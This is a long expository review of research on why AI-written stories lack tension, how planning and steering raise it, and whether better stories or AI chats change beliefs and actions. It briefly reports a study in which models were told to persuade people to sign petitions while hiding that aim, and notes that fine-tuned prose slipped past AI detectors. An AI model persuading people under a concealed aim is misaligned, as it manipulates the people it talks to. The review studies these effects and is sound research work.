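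A predictable author's stories start with less uncertainty about the ending. If readers learn that a writer's stories end happily 19 times in 20, this uncertainty falls from 0.5, its value when happy and unhappy endings are equally likely, to 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095.

*Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) reports an experiment with a game based on blackjack, in which the economists' definition helped explain how much suspense people felt. The theory is harder to apply to fiction than to a card game because it assumes that people care about the outcome, and readers must first come to care what happens to the characters.

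### Predicting the ending a hundred times

Readers can't easily report a probability after every sentence, so *Spoiler Alert* uses a language model instead. In its measure, 100-Endings, the model reads the story so far after nearly every sentence and writes 100 separate predictions of how it will end. A second model compares each prediction with the actual ending. The share of wrong predictions is the score at that point, and the average of these scores is the story's tension score. If 70 of the 100 predictions made after Ines's engine dies correctly have her reaching the hospital, the score at that point is 0.30.

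The score measures how uncertain the ending is, while the economists' formula measures how far beliefs are about to move. A second statistic therefore counts how often the scores sharply change direction over the story. A story can be high on one measure and low on the other. Ludmilla Petrushevskaya's "Poor Girl" has a very high average score of 0.925 but almost no reversals. "The Fellow" by Joy Williams, in which a writer disappears in a flood and a dog starts to speak, averages only 0.403, but its scores reverse often.

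The researchers compared stories of up to 5,000 words from four sources. They took 261 from *The New Yorker*, 100 by amateurs in guided writing workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. The other 320 came from the ten highest-ranked models on EQ-Bench, a public leaderboard on which the model Claude Sonnet 4 scores fiction out of 100.

| Source | EQ-Bench mark | Average tension | Tension in the last fifth | Tension kept after a peak |
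|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 78.6 | 0.765 | 0.607 | 52% |
| Workshop amateurs | 60.9 | 0.693 | 0.311 | 39% |
| StoryStar | 45.8 | 0.656 | 0.375 | 35% |
| Top ten models | 81.9 | 0.630 | 0.215 | 23% |

The models' stories had the least tension of the four groups, less even than the amateurs' unedited stories, although the automated judge gave them the highest marks. Most of the difference came near the end. In the last fifth of a model's story, nearly four in five predictions were right, compared with two in five for *The New Yorker*. When a model did introduce uncertainty, it soon resolved most of it.

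One weakness of the comparison is that a language model also made the predictions. It may guess other models' endings easily because their training resembles its own, in which case human readers would notice a smaller difference. The model that checked the predictions was also told to accept a prediction with a matching emotional arc, so a story could count as predictable only because it ended as warmly as expected.

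The checks with human readers were small. Five expert readers rated the tension of six stories, and their average ratings correlated with the scores at 0.66. With only six stories, a correlation that size could easily be due to chance. Models wrote all six, so the test does not show that people find *New Yorker* fiction more tense.

A story can also score high without being good. If a whale swallowed the ferry in the last line, hardly any prediction would be right, but few readers would like the ending. The researchers consider unpredictability necessary for tension but not sufficient.

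### Why automated judges miss the problem

EQ-Bench's judge marks each story on 22 criteria, such as prose quality and emotional complexity. None directly concerns tension. Adding one that does might not help, because even on the eight most closely related criteria, including how engaging and how surprising a story is, the judge scored the top ten models above *The New Yorker*, 80.8 to 78.4.

These differences are less certain than the ranking suggests. Only 53 *New Yorker* stories were the right length for marking, and the confidence interval around their overall average extends more than four marks either way, so the ten models' lead as a group could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 had a clearer lead, scoring 84.3 for stories of similar length. Still, the judge's marks show no sign of the weakness that the other measure found.

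The judge has some skill, since it ranked the three groups of human stories in a sensible order. But *Spoiler Alert* suggests that automated judges respond to outward signs of drama, such as urgent language and named emotions, without checking whether the story actually withholds anything from the reader. They may also favour writing that resembles their own. The judge also scores each story after reading all of it, when the ending is no longer a secret.

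Models may also have trouble identifying the structure of a plot. Tian and colleagues asked five models to find the turning points in film synopses. People matched the expert answers 47% of the time, and the best model matched them 31% of the time. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the newest ones may well do better.

Automated judging matters because developers use it to compare models and sometimes to train them. If the judge cannot detect a loss of tension, a model's scores could keep rising while its stories became no more gripping, or even less gripping. Some of the planning systems built to keep long stories consistent also got their good results from a model's ratings. A campaign that asked a model to pick the most exciting of ten drafts might get the most polished one instead.

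### Early climaxes, happy endings and single plots

The first detailed evidence of weak arcs came from a study of GPT-4 by Tian and colleagues. They gave it the settings and genres of recent films, had it write synopses of about 700 words, and compared them with the real ones. The opening events came at about the same point in both, but GPT-4 reached the major setback and the climax too early and dealt with them quickly. From the middle onwards, its characters' emotions were less intense than those in the real films, and the gap widened as the story went on.

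GPT-4 also wrote few unhappy endings. Fortunes fell steadily in 14.6% of the real films and 1.3% of its synopses. They fell, recovered and fell again in 9.3% of the films and 1.7% of the synopses. More than half of its synopses followed "man in a hole", the arc closest to the ferry story. One reader of its stories complained that it was "unwilling to put characters in real risk" and often had them settle their conflicts by talking.

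*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran et al., 2026) found a similar tidiness in stories by newer models. A model inferred a writing prompt that might have led to each of 10,272 published short stories. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then wrote their own stories from the prompts. Gemini 3 Flash also answered 304 multiple-choice questions about every story, such as how often it jumps in time.

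| Feature | Models' stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
| The ending brings understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |

A typical model's version of the ferry story would follow Ines from the harbour to the hospital in order and end with a remark about what people owe one another. A human writer would be more likely to begin a year later, with the boat for sale, and go back to explain why. Flashbacks and other jumps in time were more common in the human stories. They can sustain suspense by letting a writer postpone an important fact.

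A classifier that used only the questions about plot and structure distinguished human stories from machine ones with a macro-F1 score of 93.2% (macro-F1 gives the two classes equal weight). Changing the wording did little to disguise a story. When Russell and colleagues had Gemini rewrite the clichés and overblown passages in 278 of its own stories, the classifier's score fell by only 1.6 points.

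The features in the table are only tendencies. More than half of the human stories also had no subplots, and about half had a narrator who explained the theme. The models were also at a disadvantage because they worked from summaries of other people's ideas, while the human authors had developed their own. The researchers did not ask readers whether they found simpler plots less gripping, and a thriller might benefit from having a single plot.

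### Why so many plots are alike

The five models in *StoryScope* resembled one another more than any of them resembled the human writers. The average position of a model's stories was 1.6 times as far from the human average as from another model's. Of the six stories written for each prompt, the human one was the most unusual 58% of the time, compared with 17% by chance.

The models did differ in how they told stories. Claude's stories escalated the least and tended to end quietly. DeepSeek's revealed important background early, and Gemini's had the tidiest endings. GPT-5.4's often used gossip to move the plot along, and they defied readers' expectations more often than the other models' stories did.

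*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites other work on this sameness. In one study, different models repeatedly and independently produced the same plot developments. In another, *Elias in the lighthouse, again?*, Hamilton and Mimno traced the recurring names, places and professions in models' stories to the preference data used in post-training, not to the far larger body of text from which models first learn. Preference data records which of several answers people liked best.

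Sameness could reduce tension even in a well-made story. A reader may fear for the hero in a model's first "man in a hole" story, but by the twentieth knows the hero will climb out. This would matter most for a serial or a campaign that sends the same audience many stories.

### What post-training does to a story

Li, Zhu and colleagues looked for the stage of training at which stories become flat. They used four versions of OLMo 32B, an open model whose developers publish a version from each stage. The base version was trained only to predict text. The second was also trained to imitate good answers to instructions, and the third to give answers that people or other models prefer. The fourth was trained further with rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

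The researchers cut off stories from *The New Yorker*, writing workshops and StoryStar 40% to 90% of the way through and had each version continue them. They compared the continuations with the original endings. One measure was how unevenly a story moves from topic to topic. Human writers tend to score high on this because they stay with a subject for several sentences and then jump. An automated classifier also labelled the main emotion in every sentence.

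| Continuations of *New Yorker* stories | Human | Base version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of movement between topics | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variety of style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

The base version of the model was melodramatic, and its style varied greatly between stories. Post-training overcorrected both faults, leaving less conflict, surprise and variety than in the human stories. It also made the final version continue stories from every source in much the same way. The share of sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity differed by up to 17.8 percentage points between the three groups of human stories, but by only 3.3 points between the model's continuations of them.

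Li, Zhu and colleagues rejected the idea that post-training simply does what a strict editor would, cutting excess and evening out the style, because the model moved furthest from *The New Yorker*, whose stories are professionally edited.

The overcorrection may be specific to OLMo, though. The researchers also compared the base and final versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. In all three, post-training reduced the share of sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity from between 55% and 68% to between 33% and 39%, which is closer to the human figure of 41%. But the movement between topics did become more even in all three.

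Part of the difference between the first two OLMo versions may come from the prompts, because the base version received only the story while the others also received an instruction to continue it. This does not affect the later drop from the second version to the third, since both received the instruction. No readers took part, so it is unknown whether people would notice or mind the changes.

### What in post-training might be responsible

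The comparison of OLMo versions shows when the flattening happens but not why. One possible cause is the kind of answer that post-training rewards. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash wants the main point first, a clear explanation and some reassurance. If a model learns to answer this way from thousands of ordinary questions, it may do the same in fiction, where suspense depends on holding back the main point, leaving things unexplained and making the reader worry. Tian and colleagues similarly suggested that GPT-4 writes happy endings because training on human feedback pushes a model towards being positive and helpful.

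This would explain why models reveal information early, which is the most direct cause of low tension. Suppose a model explains at the start why the island has no doctor, that Ines is a trained mechanic and that a spare fuel line is on board. Each detail would improve an answer to a question about the ferry, but in the story they remove most of the suspense before the engine fails.

Another possible cause is a preference for typical text. Li, Zhu and colleagues cite research that attributes the loss of variety to the people who compare answers for preference data, because they consistently favour text that feels familiar. Even a slight bias could have a large effect if training repeatedly pushes the model towards the favoured kind of story. The finding about repeated names and professions supports this explanation, because it also points to preference data.

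These causes could all act together, and nobody has yet separated their effects by changing only one part of post-training. Writing in a single pass without revision may add to the problem.

### Planning for tension

A model's stories can be more suspenseful when its outline marks the major turning points. Tian and colleagues had a model write stories from an ordinary outline, an outline in which it had marked the point of no return, major setback and climax, and an outline with a setback and climax written by people. Readers ranked the story from the ordinary outline as the most suspenseful 8% of the time, compared with 48% for the one where the model marked its own turning points and 46% for the one with the human-written events. The human-written events were often more interesting, but some did not fit the rest of the model's plot.

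Simply asking for a particular arc was less reliable. GPT-4 produced the requested arc 54% of the time on average, and only 33% of the time when asked for a steady fall from good fortune to bad.

*Spoiler Alert* describes a more elaborate method. A model first breaks a published story into seven scenes, noting what happens in each and what technique makes it work. It then adapts this pattern to a new idea, planning what each scene reveals, what it withholds and how the stakes rise, before writing the story.

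| Model | Average tension, unaided | Average tension, with plan | Last fifth, unaided | Last fifth, with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.606 | 0.749 | 0.137 | 0.340 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.611 | 0.697 | 0.185 | 0.296 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.694 | 0.740 | 0.329 | 0.443 |

All the gains were statistically significant except GPT-5.2's gain in average tension. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly matched the *New Yorker* average of 0.765, but in the last fifth of its stories it closed less than half the gap to the *New Yorker* figure of 0.607. EQ-Bench scores did not change significantly, so the extra tension did not harm the qualities the automated judge rewards. It is unclear which part of the method matters most, or whether readers would feel as large a difference as the scores suggest.

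### Steering a story by its readers' responses

A plan fixes the events in advance but not how a reader will feel from one page to the next. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues at Rutgers University and Netflix (2026) tried to control the reader's feelings directly. Their system divides the work between three models and writes a story one segment at a time.

The first model has learned from human stories how suspense usually rises and falls. It reads the story so far and predicts how suspenseful the next segment should be, from 0 to 100. A larger model, such as GPT-5.5, then writes six versions of the segment, aiming for that score. A third model estimates how a reader would respond to each one, and the system keeps the version closest to the target. After the engine fails, the first model might lower the target from 80 to 55. If the six versions score between 40 and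 75, the system would keep the one closest to 55, perhaps a quiet scene in which Ines talks to her father while she works.

The researchers tested the system on suspense in stories and humour in stand-up comedy. In the comedy, an unguided model put a punchline in almost every segment, whereas human comedians used some segments to set up the next joke. The model steered towards a target also used some segments for setup, which shows why a target can be useful. Suspense may likewise need quieter passages for the tense ones to stand out.

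Across both subjects and two writing models, the system came 12% to 35% closer to the rise and fall in the human originals, and it lost little coherence when GPT-5.5 did the writing. The simpler alternatives did worse. Showing the model an example story improved the match by less than 5% at best. Training the writing model directly on human stories sometimes matched the rise and fall well but reduced coherence by up to 30%.

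These figures probably overstate how well the method works. For each story, the researchers counted only the best of ten attempts, so a typical attempt would be further from the original. The model that chose between the six versions also measured the final result, which gives the system an advantage over methods that did not select drafts this way.

That model judges tension better than EQ-Bench's seems to, perhaps because it estimates the response at each point instead of scoring the whole story. When its estimates for two continuations differed by more than 20 points, most human readers agreed with it in 82% of cases for suspense and 72% for humour. When they differed by less than 10 points, it was unreliable. Li, Kapadia and colleagues did not run a full comparison with human readers, because people disagree so much about suspense that it would have cost too much. The system can steer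 suspense or humour, but it has not yet been tested on balancing the two in the same story.

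## Whether better or longer stories persuade more

Planning and steering can make a model's stories more suspenseful, but it is unclear whether the improved stories change more minds. To find out, researchers would need to have a model tell the same events with more and less skill, keeping the facts and word count the same. They would then randomly assign readers to each version and measure what they believed.

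No published experiment seems to have done this. Li, Kapadia and colleagues measured the suspense in their steered stories but not the stories' effect on readers' beliefs. The closest evidence comes from stories that people wrote or revised.

### Changing a story's arc

In 2015, Robin Nabi and Melanie Green proposed that stories persuade more when they take people through emotional ups and downs. Changes of feeling should hold people's attention, making them more absorbed and more open to the story's message. Early tests were hard to interpret. In an experiment by Alam and So, for example, stories with ups and downs were more absorbing, but they were also about twice as long as the others. *Emotional Flow in Vaccine Communication* raises the same problem with earlier research.

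*Emotional shifts, event-congruent emotions, and transportation in narrative persuasion* (Schmidt, Winkler and colleagues, 2023) kept the length, order of events and message the same across versions of a story. In the first experiment, 100 people listened to a nine-minute story about Simon, a student who is close to finishing his degree but doubts he chose the right subject. Halfway through, his parents announce they are moving to China. In one version their decision inspires him, and in the other he feels abandoned. Both versions end with Simon changing subject and being very happy about it ten years later.

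In the second experiment, 108 people listened to a story about Maria, an elderly woman whose nurse starts bringing a care robot. Maria's daughter phones to confirm a Christmas visit in one version and to cancel it in the other. The robot does the same things in both.

Schmidt and colleagues expected the versions with a setback to be more persuasive, but the steadily happy ones did slightly better in both experiments. After adjusting for people's beliefs two to three weeks earlier, the difference was about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale in each, or 0.20 SD for Simon's story and 0.16 SD for Maria's. This is weak evidence, because neither result would quite reach statistical significance in a two-tailed test (*p* ≈ 0.07 and 0.052). The researchers used one-tailed tests, which are meant for an effect in the predicted direction, and this effect went the other way.

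The setback also did little to increase absorption, with a correlation with transportation of only 0.06 in the first experiment and 0.09 in the second. The happy versions may have had an advantage because people in a good mood examine a message less critically. The researchers add that the advantage might disappear in a long story, where unbroken good fortune could become dull or hard to believe.

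These experiments isolate the emotional arc by using setbacks that are unrelated to the argument, but a setback often supports a story's argument. Whether Maria's daughter visits has no bearing on whether care robots are useful. In the ferry story, however, the father's collapse is both the low point and the reason the island needs a boat, so removing it would make the story happier but also remove its argument.

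### Adding detail and rearranging plots

In *What makes a good story?*, Fischer and Thies came closer to testing improvements to a model's writing. They had ChatGPT draft two short stories about a scientist called Jean, one on neuroscience and one on astronomy, each with five scientific facts. After checking and polishing the drafts, they made versions with more vivid imagery, with more about Jean's feelings and motives, or with both. Each of 570 people read one story, with an average length of 580 words.

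Readers rated the versions with extra emotion almost a full SD higher for how much they revealed about Jean's feelings and motives, but did not like them significantly more. Even the version with both additions was liked only 0.16 SD more than the plain one, a difference that could be due to chance. The additions also made the stories longer, so a small benefit could have come from length. The outcome closest to persuasion was interest in the topic, not belief in a claim.

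Vivid detail can also give readers something to doubt. In the science funding experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, some participants who co-wrote a story about themselves said its 14-month wait for a specialist made the effects of funding cuts real to them. Others found such a long wait implausible or did not believe that funding cuts would cause it. In about 13% of the comments on what had not worked, participants said they became so involved in the personal problem that they paid less attention to science funding as a policy.

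Changes to a plot can have larger effects on absorption. Shuffling a story's parts lowers absorption, but that shows the harm done by confusion more than the benefit of skill. Green and Appel cite a more revealing experiment with the films *Memento* and *Pulp Fiction*, which both tell their stories out of chronological order. Viewers who saw the films re-edited into chronological order felt less suspense, were less absorbed and enjoyed them less. The order in which a story reveals its events can therefore matter even when the events stay the same. This is relevant to models, which use fewer jumps in time than human writers.

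Style seems to matter less consistently. In an experiment described by Green and Appel, Koopman replaced the metaphors in a chapter of a novel with literal language and, in one version, also removed devices such as alliteration. Readers of the altered versions were just as absorbed, but readers of the original showed more empathic understanding than readers of the plainest version. In one comparison, prize-winning literary stories were no more absorbing than popular fiction, but in a later one, students found literary stories more absorbing. These comparisons concern the experience of reading, so they cannot show whether better style would make a message more persuasive.

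### Suspense in arguments between people

*ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of good storytelling in ordinary arguments on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people reply with a delta symbol (Δ) to comments that changed their minds. Seven students labelled 620 posts and comments, and the researchers used the labels to train programs that scored 963,253 comments from 2013 to 2015, years before ChatGPT was released.

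| Feature of the comment | Odds ratio for changing a view |
|---|---|
| Curiosity: missing details about past events | 1.82 |
| Suspense: hints of events to come | 1.16 |
| Events in a clear order | 1.06 |
| Well-defined characters who drive the action | 1.03 |
| Surprise: unexpected information | 0.89 |

The odds ratios are for an increase of one SD in a feature, after allowing for length, the other features and differences between the people involved. A ratio above 1 means that comments with more of the feature were more likely to succeed. About 1.1% of comments in the full collection earned a delta. From that rate, one SD more suspense would correspond to a success rate of 1.3%, and one SD more curiosity to 2.1%.

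These results suggest that holding back information, which models tend to do badly in fiction, can help an argument. But the features were not randomly assigned, and a comment that makes readers curious may also contain a better argument, which the analysis did not measure. The result for surprise depends on the method, because comments containing any noticeable surprise were more likely to succeed (odds ratio 1.51). Two earlier analyses of the same forum found little connection between telling a story and changing someone's view. Most of these comments were under 100 words, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a developed plot.

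### Making readers more absorbed without changing the story

In *The Experience of Emotional Shifts in Narrative Persuasion*, Winkler, Appel and colleagues (2022) kept the story the same and used reviews to change what readers expected of it. In the first of two main experiments, 128 students read a story about Stina and Jon, former lovers who meet again in a retirement home and take their own lives when officials decide to separate them. Before reading, the students saw a positive review, a negative review or no review. In the second experiment, 91 people saw either a positive or a negative review before reading a magazine article about Yacouba Sawadogo, a farmer in Burkina Faso who found ways to stop the desert from spreading.

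Readers marked the margin wherever they felt an emotion and later rated their feelings at the most important marks. Readers who were more absorbed reported more frequent and more intense emotional shifts. These shifts had no statistically significant link with beliefs in either experiment, but in the second, readers with more intense shifts were more willing to share the story (correlation 0.35). Emotional shifts might therefore help a story spread even if they do not make it more convincing.

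The reviews had a large effect on absorption. In the first experiment, readers who saw a negative review were 0.67 SD less absorbed than those who saw no review. In the second, they were also 0.67 SD less absorbed than those who saw a positive one. Attitudes did not change significantly in either experiment, and the positive review did not significantly increase donations to a charity fighting desertification.

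The experiments were too small to rule out modest effects on attitudes, but they suggest that greater transportation doesn't necessarily mean greater persuasion. Transportation rose by 0.67 SD, about three times the gap between the students' and ChatGPT's stories in the 200-story comparison, without clearly changing what readers believed.

### A calculation from craft to belief

The likely effect of better storytelling can be estimated by multiplying two figures. Suppose better craft makes readers 0.2 SD more absorbed, and each SD of absorption raises agreement with the story's message by 0.2 SD:

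*Gain in agreement = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 SD*

This effect is 1 point out of 100 on the ferry scale, where one SD is 25 points. It is about a ninth of the 0.36 SD effect of one open conversation in the universal basic income study.

A published estimate can replace the second figure. Ashkinaze and colleagues combined their two experiments and found that each additional SD of transportation was associated with 0.21 SD more support for the policy (confidence interval 0.15 to 0.27). Using this estimate barely changes the answer, which becomes 0.042 SD. In their experiments, Schmidt and colleagues estimated 0.13 SD for Simon's story and 0.07 SD for Maria's. Winkler and colleagues found the highest figure here, a correlation of about 0.35 between transportation and approval of romance in old age.

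The next table varies both figures. An increase of 0.2 SD would roughly close the gap between the students' stories and ChatGPT's, and one of 0.45 SD would make up for the absorption lost to an AI label. The largest increase, 0.67 SD, is the effect of the reviews.

| Agreement gained per SD of transportation | Transportation up 0.2 SD | Transportation up 0.45 SD | Transportation up 0.67 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
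| 0.07 SD | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.13 SD | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.21 SD | 1.1 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 0.35 SD | 1.8 | 3.9 | 5.9 |

*(Points gained on the ferry scale of 0 to 100)*

By this calculation, a gain of 0.2 SD in transportation would not close the 2.3-point gap between the storytelling and information prompts, even with the highest estimate. A gain of 0.45 SD would close it only with the two highest estimates.

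The calculation can mislead because the second figure is usually a correlation. People who already agree with a story's message may find it more absorbing, so some of the apparent effect of transportation may come from their earlier beliefs. Schmidt and colleagues measured those beliefs in advance. The correlations between transportation and belief were 0.26 and 0.17, and adjusting for earlier beliefs cut both by about half or more. The estimates from Ashkinaze and from Winkler have no such adjustment, so they may be too high.

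The figure also differs from story to story. Each SD of absorption was associated with 0.28 points more agreement on the seven-point scale among people who heard the version in which Simon feels abandoned, but only 0.03 points more among those who heard the happy version. Maria's story showed a similar pattern, but the difference could have been due to chance. Changing how a story is written may therefore alter how much absorption matters, as well as how absorbed people are.

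Multiplying also leaves out the other ways a story can persuade, such as provoking fewer objections or making an issue feel closer. Better craft could therefore have a larger effect than the figures in the table.

The reviews allow a rough check because Winkler and colleagues measured attitudes as well as absorption. Each prediction below is the 0.67 SD change in absorption multiplied by the correlation between absorption and that attitude.

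| Attitude | Predicted difference (SD) | Observed difference (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of romance in old age | 0.23 | −0.44 |
| Acceptance of suicide in old age | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Closeness to the people of the Sahel | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Doubts about European farming methods in Africa | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Three of the differences are compatible with the predictions, but with fewer than 50 people in each group, they are also compatible with no effect. Contrary to the prediction, the less absorbed readers approved of romance more, although the difference was not statistically significant. One explanation is that average approval was already around 6 out of 7, which left little room for the story to raise it.

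Green and Brock's ice-floe experiment, which changed readers' absorption directly, suggests a higher figure. If answers varied about as much as in the other examples here, each SD of absorption corresponded to roughly 0.4 SD of agreement. However, the word search may also have stopped people from taking in the story.

### What commercial success can show

Film-makers and publishers have far more data on success than psychologists have on persuasion. Green and Appel describe a study by Laurino Dos Santos and Berger that measured how much the subject changed from one part of a story to the next in 40,000 film scripts and 10,000 television episodes. Users of the film website IMDb gave higher ratings to stories that changed subject slowly at first and quickly towards the end. A ferry story on this pattern would stay on the boat and in the harbour for its opening pages, then move rapidly between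 the engine, the hospital and the council chamber.

Emotional arcs also seem related to success. *The Data Science of Hollywood* (Del Vecchio et al., 2018) analyzed more than 6,000 film scripts and found that "man in a hole" films earned the most at the box office. These films were the most talked about, though not the best liked. GPT-4 used the same arc in more than half of its synopses, so a model can pick a commercially successful shape and still write a story with little tension. But among the free e-books studied in *The emotional arcs of stories are dominated by six basic shapes* (Reagan et al., 2016), the most downloaded arcs included a rise followed by a fall.

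Studies like these cannot show that a story shape causes success. Studios may spend more on advertising and famous actors for films with familiar plots, and the data leave out scripts that were never filmed. Even if the shape did cause success, ticket sales and ratings don't measure whether a film changed viewers' beliefs, and people can enjoy a film about a heroic bank robber without coming to approve of bank robbery.

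A successful story could still help a persuader by reaching more people, but that would not show that well-shaped stories are more convincing.

### Models trained on an author's books

Language models can already write passages that readers prefer to those of trained human writers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. Several AI models and writers with graduate training in creative writing each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of award-winning authors. Expert and ordinary readers, 159 in all, compared pairs of passages without knowing who had written them.

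When the models worked only from instructions and examples, experts strongly preferred the human writing. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT by training it further on individual authors' complete works. After that, experts preferred the model's passages, both for matching the author's style (odds ratio 8.16, where 1 means no preference) and for quality (1.87). Ordinary readers' preferences also moved towards the model. The researchers traced much of the change to the model losing habits typical of machine writing, such as frequent clichés. The median cost was $81 per author.

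The experiment is strong evidence that training can improve a model's prose, but it does not show that the prose would be more persuasive. Readers judged style and quality, not a message, and 450 words is too short to test whether a model can sustain a plot. People also aren't always influenced most by what they prefer. In the contest with expert persuaders, people found the slower, briefer AI more human than the unrestricted one, but it changed their opinions less.

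Better prose might help indirectly, by concealing that an AI wrote the story. AI detection programs flagged 97% of the passages written from instructions alone but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. Readers are less absorbed in stories labeled as AI-written, and better prose might avoid that loss if it also made human readers less likely to suspect AI. A persuader who disclosed the use of AI would lose this benefit.

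### What long serials have changed

Better storytelling may make little difference in ten minutes but much more over several months. Listeners to a serial have time to grow attached to the characters, and the story can return to its message without repeating an argument. Some of the evidence for this comes from surveys of viewers, such as one described in *Stories in Action* of people who had watched episodes of four American television dramas with storylines about organ donation. Viewers who were more emotionally involved believed more strongly that donation was important, but they may have been more involved because they already cared about it.

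Field studies of serials offer stronger evidence. In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009) tested a radio drama about two fictional communities in conflict, broadcast in Rwanda while the country was still recovering from the 1994 genocide. She randomly assigned communities to listen to this drama or to one about health. Researchers visited every month for a year and played the latest episodes to groups of listeners.

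The drama did little to change listeners' personal beliefs about prejudice and violence, but it changed what they thought was normal or proper in their community, for example about marrying across groups and voicing disagreement. It also seemed to change behaviour. At the end, the researchers gave each group a stereo and recordings to share. Groups that had heard the health drama tended to hand them to a local official without much debate, while groups that had heard the conflict drama argued more about what to do and were more inclined to manage them together.

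A television serial in Nigeria also changed knowledge and attitudes. *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change* (Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco, 2019) studied about 5,000 people aged 18 to 25. Some watched eight episodes, about three hours in total, of *MTV Shuga*, a drama about young people with storylines on HIV. Others watched a different drama. Eight months later, the *MTV Shuga* viewers knew more about HIV than the other group, had less favourable attitudes to risky sex and were twice as likely to get tested. Among women, they also had lower rates of sexually transmitted disease.

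The effects were stronger among viewers who were more involved in the story, as transportation theory predicts, but involvement was not randomly assigned. Some viewers also saw extra material about what other young people thought. This made no significant difference, so the drama in Nigeria seems to have influenced viewers directly more than through perceived norms, the opposite of the pattern in Rwanda.

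The longest exposure was in Brazil, where the Globo network's soap operas reached different areas in different years. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) uses this staggered expansion to study births from 1970 to 1991. In the soap operas, 72% of leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one. A woman's chance of giving birth in a given year was about half a percentage point lower in areas that received Globo, a relative fall of about 5%.

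Globo did not expand at random, and television brings news and advertising as well as drama. But parents in areas with Globo were also more likely to name babies after current soap opera characters, which suggests that the dramas themselves had an influence. The study measured births rather than opinions, so it cannot show whether women came to believe that small families were better or came to see them as normal.

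Behaviour changed after all three serials, but none of the studies isolates the effect of length, because none compared a long serial with a short story that had the same message. The Rwandan and Nigerian studies compared one serial with another, and the Brazilian study compared areas with and without a network. Features other than length could explain the results. Rwandan listeners heard the episodes together and talked about them afterwards. *MTV Shuga* gave viewers practical information about HIV that a leaflet could also have supplied. In Brazil, whole communities could watch the same characters for years, so neighbours as well as television might have influenced women.

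Longer exposure does not always change attitudes more. Three hours of television changed attitudes in Nigeria, while a year of radio in Rwanda left personal beliefs almost as they were. The topics explain part of the difference, since learning about HIV threatens fewer loyalties than reconsidering the causes of a genocide. Direct comparisons of length are rare and involve much shorter material. *Persuasive Mechanisms and Effects of Narrative Video Political Ad* (2023) reports an experiment comparing 30-second and 60-second story adverts from the 2018 American elections for senator and governor. The effect of length on attitudes to the candidate depended on whether the advert supported or attacked someone.

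## Whether stories would help models move people to act

The serial dramas in Rwanda, Nigeria and Brazil changed what people did, but most research on AI persuasion measures only opinions. A campaign that needs volunteers, donors or signatures has to get people to act, and many of the people it wants already agree with it.

### Petitions and donations

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg and colleagues had models try to get people to sign real petitions and give money. They ran one experiment in September 2025 and another in March 2026, and collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Each experiment covered eight causes, such as protecting trees, changing the voting system and letting asylum seekers work. They instructed the model to persuade the participant to sign without revealing that aim. Conversations lasted about seven minutes,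 and a control group chatted about something neutral, such as recycling.

The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in September and by 19.7 points in March, when the researchers used some newer models and prompts designed to get people to act. These are large effects for a short chat. In March, support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

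Effects were smaller on actions that took money or effort. In September, participants could give away part of a bonus of between 50p and £4, and those who had talked to a persuasive model gave 8p more on average, or 4.9 percentage points more of the bonus. They could also click a button up to 100 times to earn the charity 3p a click. Those who had talked to a persuasive model made 2.3 extra clicks, worth about 7p, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

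### Changing minds and mobilising supporters

The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.05 across 15 conditions in September and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in March.

With so few conditions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 for the September result and from −0.6 to 0.8 for the March result. Participants' own reports of how much they learned are better evidence. Conditions in which people said they learned more had larger effects on support for the petition (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but not on signing it (−0.15 and −0.16).

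Prompts that called for facts about the issue also had an advantage in changing opinions but not in getting people to sign. In September, such a prompt raised support by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200, but their effects on signing were almost the same (12 and 13 percentage points). In March, it was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

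Opinions moved mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. For example, a voter who wants the night ferry closed might go from 20 to 35 on the scale after hearing about the 41 patients and still not sign anything. A voter who starts at 95 can't move much further, but may sign as soon as someone asks. Hackenburg and colleagues relate this to a distinction political scientists make between persuasion, which changes minds, and mobilisation, which gets people who already agree to act. They also found that the pattern could not be explained by supporters already being near the top of the scale.

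### Eight ways to ask for a signature

In the March experiment, about 1,000 people talked to a model using each of eight strategies.

| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Effect on signing (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
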